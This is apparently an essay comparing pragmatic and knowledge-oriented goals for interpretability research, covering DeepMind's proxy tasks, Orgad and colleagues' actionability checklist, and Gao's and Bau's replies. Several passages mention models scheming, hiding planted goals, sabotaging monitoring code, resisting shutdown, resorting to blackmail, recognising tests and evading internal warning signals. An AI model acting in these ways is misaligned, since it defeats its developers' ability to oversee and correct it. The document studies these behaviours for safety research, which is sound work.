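# Pragmatic and knowledge-oriented goals for interpretability research

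## What interpretability produces and the two ways to judge it

Interpretability is research that tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs. It is needed because developers train language models instead of writing their rules by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs are good. Someone with a copy of the model can read every weight and still not know why it handled one question well and another badly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this as a reversal of ordinary science. Interpretability researchers start with the exact equations and look for an explanation that a person can follow, whereas a physicist studying the weather starts with observations and looks for equations.

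Interpretability researchers disagree about what counts as success. Some judge work by what it lets people do, such as catching a model that deceives its users. Others judge it by what it lets people know about the model, even if nobody has a use for that knowledge yet. A third view is that researchers can use decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, to score both kinds of value in one framework.

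### What the research studies

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, traces how the central question of interpretability research has changed. Early researchers mostly worked with models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. With the rise of large neural networks, researchers began to ask why a model had made one particular decision, and they devised scores for how much each part of an input had mattered. Later, as models grew able to handle situations far from their training data, researchers asked how a model solves a whole class of problems. This work, which studies a model's internal computations, is usually called mechanistic interpretability.

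When a model processes an input, each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives and passes them on. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A feature is a property of the input that some pattern of activations represents. For example, Olah's *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* describes features in image models that detect cars, edges, curves and floppy ears. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

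Sharkey and colleagues explain that single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of thing rather than standing for one feature. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one attempt to get around this problem. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that people can try to label. It approximates an activation vector *x* by a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … (plus a constant), where each *d* is a direction in activation space, each *f* is the strength of one feature, and nearly all the strengths are zero. The sum never equals *x* exactly, and researchers call the difference approximation error.

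A steering vector is a direction *v* that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations *x* to change the model's behaviour. The activations become *x* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the intervention. The simplest way to find a steering vector is to run the model on two contrasting prompts and take the difference between the activations.

Researchers can steer a model without explaining it, which raises the question of what counts as interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, sorts research by what researchers work with and what they are trying to achieve.

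| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| With the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Steering, or probes that watch for misuse |
| With inputs and outputs only | Black-box interpretability, such as reading the reasoning that a model writes out | Standard machine learning |

The team once worked only in the top left cell, but its scope now includes everything except standard machine learning. This matters for the dispute because some of the successes that people credit to interpretability researchers come from outside that cell.

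### What comes out of it

Some interpretability research produces findings about a model. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers who analyzed the network found that it used a Fourier transform. It represented the numbers as waves and combined the waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Other researchers can check whether a finding like this is right or wrong.

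Other work yields methods, such as a better SAE or a recipe for steering. The test of a method is whether it does a job better than the alternatives, since a method can't be true or false. One project can yield both a finding and a method, and it may not be obvious which one matters. Google DeepMind's post gives the example of a study that members of the team supervised, in which researchers found SAE features that seemed to track whether a language model had facts about a named entity. Steering with those features made the model invent answers or decline questions it could have answered. The team thought the study mattered less for what it revealed about invented answers than as evidence that SAEs can find things nobody was looking for.

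Interpretability also produces explanations for users, such as doctors or bank customers, who have no interest in neural networks. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a standard example in which a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have granted one at £45,000. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It relates the model's inputs to its outputs without describing its inner workings. Much of the older literature on testing explanations concerns this kind, and its lessons do not necessarily apply to circuit diagrams that specialists draw for each other.

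### Faithfulness, belief and action

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of who reads it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. For example, someone who used ordinary adding and carrying to explain the network that learned clock arithmetic would predict its answers correctly but describe the wrong algorithm.

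Whether an explanation is faithful to the model is a separate question from what a person comes to believe after reading it, and from what the person then does. In an example from Buchholz, Anne applies for a loan, the bank refuses, and she concludes that she earns too little, when in fact she transposed two digits of her salary on the form. To extend the example, suppose that she earns £53,000 but typed £35,000, and that the bank now explains that a higher income would have got her the loan. The explanation is faithful, since the income on file did drive the refusal. But it also confirms Anne's false belief, and she may look for a second job when she only needed to correct the form. A clerk who told her to check her figures would have helped her more without explaining anything about the model. And if the bank had stopped offering the loan in the meantime, even a true belief about the digits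 would not have got it for her.

Researchers measure faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the model, which doesn't require a reader. Belief-based evaluation measures how accurate a finding or method makes people's beliefs, so researchers have to find out what people think. Action-based evaluation measures how the finding or method changes decisions and outcomes. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* gives an example in which one study could record both beliefs and actions. An auditor has to decide whether to flag a model as trained on toxic text, and the study could record that decision along with the probability the auditor assigns to toxic training.

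Writers on interpretability often shift from one of these to another. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. This definition makes usefulness part of understanding, so a researcher who has the mechanism exactly right but can neither predict nor change anything with it does not understand the network. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and David Bau of Northeastern University both co-wrote the review, and within the year they were defending quite different priorities. The review does include a warning that it need not reflect each author's own view.

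People who want knowledge for its own sake often make a similar mistake. They measure how well an explanation fits the model and take a good fit as a sign that someone has learned something, even though a circuit can fit perfectly and still be too large for anyone to understand.

### Motive and yardstick

The terms "pragmatic" and "curiosity-driven" tend to blur the difference between a researcher's reason for starting a project and the standard for judging its result, because people use each term for both.

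Google DeepMind's post describes a project from the group around Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. It began with curiosity about the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to correspond to that character. Only then did they begin to judge the work partly by practical tests, such as whether holding the direction at a high value would make the model harder to talk out of its safety rules without making it less capable.

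Research with a practical motive can also be judged by the knowledge it produces. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, which the same post discusses, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The motive was practical, since a developer would like to find such a goal before releasing a model, but the investigators' success depended on whether they identified the goal correctly.

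Defending curiosity as a motive for research doesn't settle how to judge the results, and someone who demands practical tests need not start from a practical problem. Separating the motive for research from the standard for judging it resolves much of the apparent disagreement in the later exchange, though not all.

### Earlier attempts to say what explanations are for

Chris Olah, whose image-model examples appear above, used to compare interpretability with the discovery of the microscope. Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, recalls hearing him make the comparison in a talk seven or eight years before she wrote her essay, and she thinks the link with basic science caught on. The comparison is appealing because people valued the microscope for what it revealed before they knew what cures would follow.

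Other researchers were asking how to test explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) began from the principle that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution, and they proposed three kinds of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of doctors making diagnoses with the system's help, compared against a reasonable baseline. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), one demanding baseline is how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task.

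Human-grounded evaluation has people do a simplified task to check whether an explanation conveys the general idea. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the input would have to change for the output to be different. In a binary forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations.

Functionally grounded evaluation measures a formal property of the explanation as a proxy for its value to a reader, so it needs no experiments on people. It suits early-stage methods and cases where such experiments would be impractical or unethical.

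The scheme matches action, belief and faithfulness only roughly. Doctors' diagnoses are actions, and forward simulation is a fair test of belief. But forward simulation tests beliefs about the model, whereas a doctor mainly needs accurate beliefs about the patient, and an explanation might improve one without the other. Functionally grounded tests can measure faithfulness or other properties, such as how short the explanation is.

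In this literature, "pragmatic" meant something different from what it means in the current dispute. Philosophers distinguish a non-pragmatic theory of explanation, on which an explanation is the correct answer to a question, from a pragmatic theory, on which it is a good answer for a particular audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) favored the pragmatic theory, because explanations that users cannot understand seemed pointless. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (*Minds and Machines*, 2019) made users' understanding the goal of XAI.

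Páez, a philosopher at the Universidad de los Andes, was prepared to give up some truth to reach that goal. Traditionally an explanation has to be true, but he thought true explanations of an opaque model's decisions were usually unattainable. He argued that a simplified stand-in for the model, false in places, could still give a doctor or a parole officer a real understanding of it. He did not think usefulness should be the deciding test, however. In his view, the field was after more than functional understanding, his term for grasping only what a model is for and how well it works. His pragmatic turn was therefore towards a certain state of mind in the user, though he saw that action does not follow automatically from it. He wrote that trusting a model involves a decision to accept an output and act on it, and people with the same information will decide differently because their goals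 and tolerance for risk differ.

Buchholz organised the disagreements using the epistemological principle that someone with an end concerning belief or understanding ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. Before one can say which method (the instrument) is suitable, one has to specify what the explanation should explain (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder) and why (the goal). LIME, for example, approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a particular prediction, and its inventors meant it for the system's users. Counterfactual explanations, such as the one about the loan, are for people whose data the system processes. On this account, much of the disagreement over methods comes from differences over the ends they should serve.

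Buchholz treats an explanation as a means to an epistemic end, which is to change what its recipient believes or understands. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use similar language in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, but for them the end is a better decision.

### The exchange that began in December 2025

The dispute had been building for some months. By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, Nanda had moved away from the hope that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. That August, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) went through the objections he kept hearing from colleagues. He rejected most of them but conceded that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer, and asked the field for more concrete successes.

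On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in a post that it had replaced its aim of complete reverse-engineering with what it called pragmatic interpretability, which tests research on tasks tied to a practical safety goal. Since the goal usually concerns future models, researchers work on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Nanda (2025) argued for the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, at about the same time.

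Leo Gao replied on 5 December with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Writing for himself, not for his colleagues on OpenAI's interpretability team, he defended ambitious interpretability, which aims to fully understand how neural networks work, and gave practical reasons for seeking that understanding. That same month, at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the organisers asked Bau for his opinion of the DeepMind post. He answered with a defence of scientific curiosity, which he posted online on 9 December as *In Defense of Curiosity*.

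Guo, Ustun and Hullman first posted their paper giving the decision-theoretic answer in June 2025, half a year before the DeepMind post. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, and its current text discusses the pragmatic turn in mechanistic interpretability. Hullman's essay replies directly to the post. She welcomes the call for concrete tasks, complains that nobody has defined what a concrete task is, and proposes a definition that lets a study examine people's beliefs as well as their actions.

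## The case for judging by effects on action

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gives two reasons for judging interpretability by results. The first is that the team wants its research to help the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The second is that, in the team's experience, researchers are poor judges of whether their own work is making progress. The second reason would also hold for people with other aims.

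### From a distant goal to a task

A project in the team's style begins with a theory of change, an account of how the research could make AGI safer. The researcher then picks a North Star, Google DeepMind's name for an intermediate goal that would leave the world better prepared. Next, the researcher chooses a proxy task, which the team judges by whether success on it would make the researcher more confident of progress towards the North Star. If it wouldn't, the researcher should find another task.

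In his talk, Nanda described choosing projects through a series of filters. He starts with everything his team could do to help and keeps the work that a good outcome seems to depend on. He then narrows this to work that suits interpretability researchers better than other people, and finally to work that his team can test on existing models. He thinks far more projects pass the last filter than did a year earlier, because newer models do things that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as detecting when someone is testing them.

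A companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, explains where the North Stars come from, and one of its theories of change is the "science of misalignment". Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the code that monitors AI systems. Its developers need to know whether it was pursuing a hidden aim or was just confused, because a hidden aim calls for an alarm and a thorough repair, while confusion calls for a milder response. Google DeepMind considers this more tractable than proving that a model is safe, since the investigators only have to gather evidence about one incident. The team chose goals of this kind because it thinks interpretability researchers are good at producing qualitative insights but bad at producing complete or precise ones, and so should avoid plans that depend on a near-certain explanation.

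One theory of change can lead to several North Stars. Someone who wants to catch an AI scheming against its developers could aim to identify hidden goals, with the experiment by Marks and colleagues as the proxy task. They could also aim to detect deception, with the proxy task of catching models lying in natural settings, such as when someone asks a model whether it faked its tests. But they would first have to collect natural examples and establish that they really are deception, which is hard enough that the team thinks it reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples are available.

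### Simple methods first, and a deadline

Once there is a task, the researcher first tries the methods that take the least effort, a rule the team calls method minimalism. These include rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, adding a steering vector, and prefilling, in which the researcher starts the model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. When the team investigated why a model had resisted being shut down, reading its reasoning and editing the prompt were enough.

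The rule exists because interpretability researchers, including those on the team, tend to prefer intellectually satisfying techniques. Each extra layer of complexity adds settings to tune and places for bugs, and every mistake takes longer to find on a large model. The rule still allows complicated methods, and the team would welcome one from ambitious reverse-engineering if it verifiably worked on an important task. The team wants people who develop new methods to start with a task on which the standard methods have failed, find out why they failed, and include those methods in the final comparison.

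The team recommends trying prompting first, even on problems that seemed to suit interpretability researchers because they needed access to the model's internals. It argues that the researcher may have been wrong about what the problem needs, and that trying prompting takes little effort.

The deadline applies to exploration, when the researcher is following their curiosity and has no task yet. The team sets a limit in advance, ideally two weeks, and stops every few days to ask whether anything interesting has come up. At the end, the researcher looks for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found, preferably with help from someone outside the project. If there is no such task, the researcher should move on, or set one further deadline and keep to it. The team allows more time where experiments are inherently slow, such as when designing new network architectures, and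 says people can treat the two weeks as a check-in.

### Focused and exploratory projects

In a focused project, the proxy task comes first and guides the decisions. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by members of the team, started from the problem that training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints a capable model might pick up that it is in a training environment. Their North Star was to control what a model learns from such data. As a proxy task, they took data in which every example contained a misleading cue and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several methods failed, they succeeded by deleting the directions that represented the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. They changed the dataset and the methods during the project but kept the same task.

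In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity and use the proxy task at the end as a check. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team also supervised, wanted to know what a reasoning model learns when developers train it to write out long chains of thought before answering. They took text that a reasoning model had written and measured, word by word, how far its predictions differed from those of the base model, the version without the reasoning training. The predictions differed in only a few places, mainly at the start of sentences in which the model reconsidered, such as those beginning with "Wait". When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly competently. They guessed that the base model already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text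 and the reasoning model only signalled when to reconsider. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team wants exploratory projects to start in what it calls a robustly useful setting, one that resembles future systems in important ways and looks promising from several points of view. Real cases of deception in deployed models qualify, but toy models and very small language models do not, nor do models deliberately trained to misbehave, because the findings may be quirks of an artificial set-up. The team will still support a project on such models if it has a convincing North Star and proxy task, so it can recommend the hidden-goal experiment.

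Jack Lindsey's group is an exception to the limits that Nanda's team sets on curiosity-driven research. The group began its study of the Assistant character without a clear goal, and it uses objective tasks as a final check but does not find them much help along the way. Nanda's team considers the group unusually successful at exploration. It attributes this to Lindsey's good research taste and the group's early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find, and it doubts that many readers have either advantage. That may be right, but some of the exploratory work the team most admires came from people who worked without its deadline, and the team does not compare what other researchers achieve with and without one.

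### Why a finding needs a test, and why a test is not enough

The argument starts from how easily researchers fool themselves. Nanda gave Wiblin an example from Bau's research group, which had altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the altered model gave train directions to Rome, so it looked as if the researchers had rewritten a stored fact. Later work suggested that they might instead have added a new, very strong association while leaving the old fact in place. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower to such a model and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it may answer Rome. Nanda thinks the original paper was good work, but he uses it to show that several explanations can fit one result. The difference matters in practice because removing dangerous knowledge from a model makes it safer than masking that knowledge does.

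The team uses its own work on SAEs as an example. For much of 2024 it tried to improve them and judged progress by their approximation error. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be, or what a lower error implied about what an SAE could do. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year.

An objective task helps because researchers can fail at it. The team learned more about SAEs by giving them specific tasks, partly because some of its predictions were wrong. For the same reason, the team asks researchers not to state their evidence only in their field's own terms. For example, saying that a feature has a causal role and that its top examples suggest it represents awareness of being tested is weak evidence. Researchers have better evidence if they show that a steering vector built from prompts about testing changes how often a model resorts to blackmail.

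The Eiffel Tower case also shows a limit to this step, which the team doesn't make explicit. The altered model passed an objective test, since it gave the train directions that the researchers' explanation predicted. The question about Obama exposed the problem because the two explanations predicted different answers to it. So a successful intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations would have predicted failure. Method minimalism doesn't guarantee such a test, and a researcher who stops at the first method that works may never run one.

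Finally, a true finding may be of no use. In his talk, Nanda said that a proxy task helps researchers find true insights because it is objective, and useful ones because it stands in for a goal that matters. Other researchers had already recommended testing interpretability on "downstream tasks". The team chose the word "proxy" instead because a downstream task can confirm that an insight is true without showing that it is important, and to remind people that the task isn't the real goal.

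How much of this case a reader should accept depends on their goals. The team says its main priority is AGI and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It gives extra weight to work that would be useful in two to five years, in case AGI arrives that soon. Someone who wants to understand neural networks for the sake of science can reject all of these premises, and therefore most of the case for North Stars. The team accepts this, but thinks such a person should still test insights on objective tasks, because researchers can deceive themselves whatever their goal.

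The conclusion is also narrower than the word "pivot" suggests, because it concerns the marginal researcher, who is deciding what to do next given what everyone else already does. The team thinks this person will probably have more impact with a safety-relevant proxy task on a modern model. It believes that curiosity-driven research already gets more than its share of effort, but it calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not want it to stop. Someone who thinks basic science is very valuable can still agree that the next researcher would probably have more impact elsewhere.

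The team's second claim, which it calls more controversial, is that people should judge ambitious reverse-engineering in the same way as everything else, by how much it helps with tasks rather than by approximation error. This claim is broader than the first because it applies to everyone who does such work, including those who should be doing it. An advocate of ambitious interpretability could easily accept the claim about the marginal researcher and still reject this one.

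### How much room the view leaves for knowledge

The team accepts proxy tasks that test understanding, not just interventions. For a project whose purpose is to explain something, it asks only for a falsifiable prediction that a certain intervention will have a certain effect if the hypothesis is right. One of its examples is the hypothesis that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, deleting that direction will make the model comply with such requests, which is easy to check. A researcher who thinks they know why a model behaves deceptively could look for the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, or construct an unusual input that should cause the model to make a mistake if they are right.

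Tests like these measure whether a researcher's beliefs about the model are accurate, so by the definitions used here they are partly belief-based evaluation. The team adds the condition that the subject of the belief must matter for the North Star. If understanding a phenomenon would serve that goal, any fair test of that understanding will do, even one unrelated to safety. For example, nobody needs a base model that backtracks when another model signals it to, but the hybrid reasoning model experiment was a good way to test the explanation.

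The standard of proof also depends on what the project contributes. Researchers who propose a method have to show that it does better than its rivals, but those who explain a phenomenon do not need to show that their tools beat every alternative. In the hybrid experiment, for instance, the team did not think it very important to compare the word-by-word measure with other ways of comparing two models.

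In practice, this leaves less room for knowledge than it might seem to. The team thinks most safety-relevant contributions at present are methods, because today's models are far from the ones it worries about and facts about today's models will soon be out of date. A finding about a current model counts as a contribution to understanding only if the finding itself is relevant to safety.

### Actionable interpretability

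In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) defend a similar standard on broader grounds. They complain that interpretability research rarely changes anything outside its own field, and they think it lacks agreed criteria for success rather than better methods. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

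Under Orgad and colleagues' definition, work that aims to explain or analyse a model is actionable if it produces insights about the model that inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. A practitioner who reads an explanation and then does what they were already going to do has not acted on it, so a study has to establish what would have happened without the insight. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to do this by comparing interventions on a model's internals with prompting or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and by testing whether explanations for users improve people's decisions or speed.

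Orgad and colleagues treat actionability as varying along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the results "could inform safety research" to instructions that someone else could follow. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action has worthwhile effects. Some proposals for checking scientific models, so that people can trust their predictions, are concrete but have little validation. A study of the chess program AlphaZero ranks high on both dimensions because the researchers extracted new chess concepts that human players could learn. Much early work on circuits ranks low on both. Orgad and colleagues still call such exploratory work imperative, and point out that one early account of how transformers store information later led to methods for editing what a model knows.

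They turn the standard into a checklist for researchers:

1. Define a specific problem that the research aims eventually to solve.
2. Identify the audience, such as developers, practitioners or policymakers.
3. Propose concrete decisions or interventions that the insights make possible.
4. Where possible, carry out the proposed action and demonstrate its effects.
5. Use realistic settings, including large models and data that nobody made up for the purpose.
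6. Check that the result beats standard baselines, holds up across models and settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and gives the intended audience explanations they can use.

Nanda's team at DeepMind could endorse most of this list. The main disagreement is over which goals count. Orgad and colleagues include improvements in performance as well as safety, and they name Nanda and colleagues among those who treat safety as the only actionable goal. One success story Orgad and colleagues cite is the discovery of "induction heads", components that let a transformer pick up a pattern from earlier in its input. This discovery influenced the design of a rival kind of network called Mamba. It is interpretability at its most useful by the standard of Orgad and colleagues, but the benefit is hard to see by DeepMind's, since a better network design makes AI more capable without making it safer.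 Some safety researchers would count it as a harm.

Orgad and colleagues describe DeepMind's position a little too strictly, however. The DeepMind team says it would follow roughly the same approach if it had different goals. In the companion post, the team also welcomes work that is useful in today's products, whether or not it makes them safer, because real users provide honest feedback. The two groups differ more in why they value present-day tasks. Orgad and colleagues value a better diagnosis or a more efficient repair for its own sake, while Nanda's team at DeepMind values success on today's models mainly as evidence about how to handle later ones.

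If prompting beats a method that uses a model's internals, Nanda's team would use the prompt and consider the problem solved. Orgad and colleagues would count this result against the interpretability method, and they admit that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence of an advantage.

### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it, and proxy tasks are clearly vulnerable to this. The DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every case of strategic deception. Even the hidden-goal experiment has a similar flaw. The investigators had a dataset that included a few obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate search for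 those documents. The team doubts that these approaches would work on a goal that nobody had planted.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, endorses the move to proxy tasks but finds this risk throughout the framework. It objects mainly that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its North Star.

The team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, to try their methods on different kinds of data, and to change the task when it no longer serves its purpose. When no current system is a good enough stand-in, it usually recommends waiting. Anthropic's work on steering a model so that it no longer recognised tests suggests a more specific precaution. Tuning the steering until the model stopped recognising tests was legitimate, but tuning it until the model misbehaved would have been a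 mistake, because the researchers were trying to find out how often it misbehaved.

None of this gives the reviewer the warning signal they asked for, and probably no one could provide it. If researchers could measure how far a proxy had drifted from the North Star, they could measure progress towards the North Star directly and wouldn't need a proxy. But they can hold back a second task that serves the same goal and avoid tuning anything on it. A lie detector that does well on the first task and badly on the second has probably learned the quirks of the first.

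Goodhart's law therefore limits the method, but it is no reason to prefer the measures the team abandoned. Approximation error is also a proxy, and researchers spent months trying to reduce it without a clear account of the goal it was supposed to serve. This made them less likely to notice if reducing it didn't help.

### Whether cheap baselines crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, raises a different worry. Pragmatic interpretability is meant both to teach researchers something real about how a model works and to improve a chosen metric, such as the rate of deception. But studying a model's internals takes a lot of work, and when results are judged by the metric, they have to compete with black-box methods that avoid that work. The blogger argues that the lines of research that survive will be the ones that beat those baselines, whether or not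 they taught anyone anything, and that people will eventually ask only whether the metric improved. The blogger concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

The blogger's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. Researchers train a language model to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the translating model might describe things the activation does not contain. The blogger thinks the technique therefore fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety tool, since it might indicate that a model was thinking about being tested when the model wasn't.

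These are serious weaknesses, but the example does little to support the argument. The blogger doesn't show that pressure to beat baselines caused them. The weaknesses are failures of faithfulness, which an objective test is a good way to catch. If the translated text says that a model has noticed it is being tested, researchers can remove the signs of the test and see whether the text and the behaviour change. Orgad and colleagues argue more generally that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

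Nanda's team can also answer that methods and explanations are judged by different standards: only methods have to beat baselines, while a project that explains something just has to make a good prediction. The team also doesn't ask anyone to keep using resource-intensive tools. If reading a model's written reasoning explains its behaviour, as it did in the shutdown case, researchers have gained understanding from a black-box method. The blogger seems to assume that real understanding has to come from inside the model, which is a view about mechanistic interpretability in particular.

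The worry still applies in a weaker form. The team says that most of the valuable contributions are currently methods, so most projects will be compared with baselines, and tools that lose will attract fewer people. A two-week deadline and a comparison with prompting would not reveal whether one of those tools would have led to a deeper understanding after several more years of work. Explanatory work is exempt only if the explanation already bears on safety, so someone who studies a small, old model in the hope of learning about neural networks in general would struggle to qualify.

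## The case for judging by what people come to know

Leo Gao and David Bau both think researchers should try to understand neural networks even when the results have no immediate practical use. Their arguments start from different premises, so someone could accept either one and reject the other. Gao values understanding because he expects people to need it later, when they have to make much more powerful AI safe. Bau also values it for its own sake and for how it benefits the people who acquire it.

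### Understanding for later use

Nanda had already expressed the pessimism that Gao was answering. The summary of Wiblin's interview with Nanda describes the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead", because competition will push companies to deploy human-level AI before anyone can deeply and reliably understand what it is thinking. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives no timetable, but he argues that understanding can do two things that less ambitious methods can't.

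Interpretability can help decide between hypotheses that behaviour alone can't settle. A model that is scheming against its developers may act just like one that isn't. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each run yields a few facts, which the programmer may piece together into a misleading story. A debugger shows the program's internal state, and programmers who switch to one often find they had made several wrong assumptions.

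Developers who understand why a safety technique works can also better predict which changes would break it. Without that understanding, they are like someone who toggles settings until broken software runs again. AGI will probably be very different from current models, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Gao thinks many pragmatic techniques will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

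The altered model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome supports the first argument only in part. Two explanations fit its behaviour, but a further question was enough to tell them apart. Gao's argument is stronger when no practical behavioural test can distinguish the explanations, for example because the model can detect when someone is testing it. The second argument depends on researchers learning something about neural networks in general, since a complete account of one model could become obsolete along with the model.

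A third argument comes from a commenter under Gao's post, who thinks pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less than ambitious ones. Many safety techniques find a warning signal and then push the model to produce less of it. When the signal comes from the model's internals, this rewards models that misbehave without triggering it. A researcher who understood the cause of the misbehavior could correct it directly, and that understanding might also make the signal harder to evade. The comparison matters only if ambitious work succeeds in time.

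In all these arguments, people eventually act on what they learn, so Gao can accept that interpretability should eventually help people make AI safe. He disagrees with Nanda's team about how to measure progress until then.

### Bau's three perspectives

Bau divides his lab's research goals into three perspectives, which he calls adversarial, empowerment and scientific.

The adversarial perspective is the closest to Google DeepMind's. A model's output can differ from what it represents internally, and researchers want something like a lie detector to expose the difference. Bau expects the pragmatic turn to produce more of this work. He also asks whether a hidden objective or a censored topic amounts to lying at all, a question that the builder of a lie detector might skip. He thinks a more basic study of deception would trace a model's intent to create a false belief, including how the model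 reasons about what other people believe.

The empowerment perspective concerns what people will still know and think about in a world full of capable AI. Bau thinks this is the most important kind of interpretability research and that the field does too little of it. Most machine learning researchers try to make AI smarter, but interpretability researchers can try to make people more knowledgeable, as in the study that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero.

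From the scientific perspective, AI gives researchers a second clear example of rational thought, after human beings, and they can take this one apart and inspect every calculation. Bau thinks this could turn old philosophical questions about belief, meaning and agency into scientific ones. He compares the moment to the Copernican revolution, with the human mind losing its place at the centre. He thinks people should pursue these questions even if they have no practical reason to.

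Bau spent his talk defending the scientific perspective, although he ranks empowerment higher. The two need different evidence, because a handful of specialists could achieve the scientific goal by finding out how a model represents meaning, whereas empowerment requires that other people understand more than before. Of the three perspectives, empowerment therefore most clearly calls for belief-based evaluation.

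### Galileo's telescope

Bau's main example comes from Venice. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making lenses for spectacles. Bau calls this "pragmatic glassmaking" and does not belittle it, since he would be nearly blind without his own glasses. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own, and improved the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators saw the military potential and doubled his salary.

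Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky because, according to Bau, he was "just curious". He saw craters on the moon and moons around Jupiter, and Bau credits him with the first direct evidence that the Earth is one planet among others.

A reader, Davi, objected that this made Galileo's act look like idle curiosity, when Galileo had looked at the sky hoping to help answer the great scientific questions he had long been wrestling with. Bau agreed, replying that some questions are more important than others and that he wasn't recommending "idle random musings". He edited the post to say more about the debate over whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Another reader, Dan, suggested that Galileo was curious because the telescope might give definite answers to questions people could previously only speculate about.

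The concession brings Bau closer to Nanda's team, which also wants exploratory researchers to choose their subjects carefully. They still disagree about what can make a question important. Bau considers a question important if its answer would change how people see themselves. Dan's comment suggests that researchers also need some way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Measures that need no outside task

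Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback. He has no precise definition of full understanding, but he notes that AI developers have made rapid progress without one for AGI. He proposes two kinds of measure that compare an explanation with the model itself.

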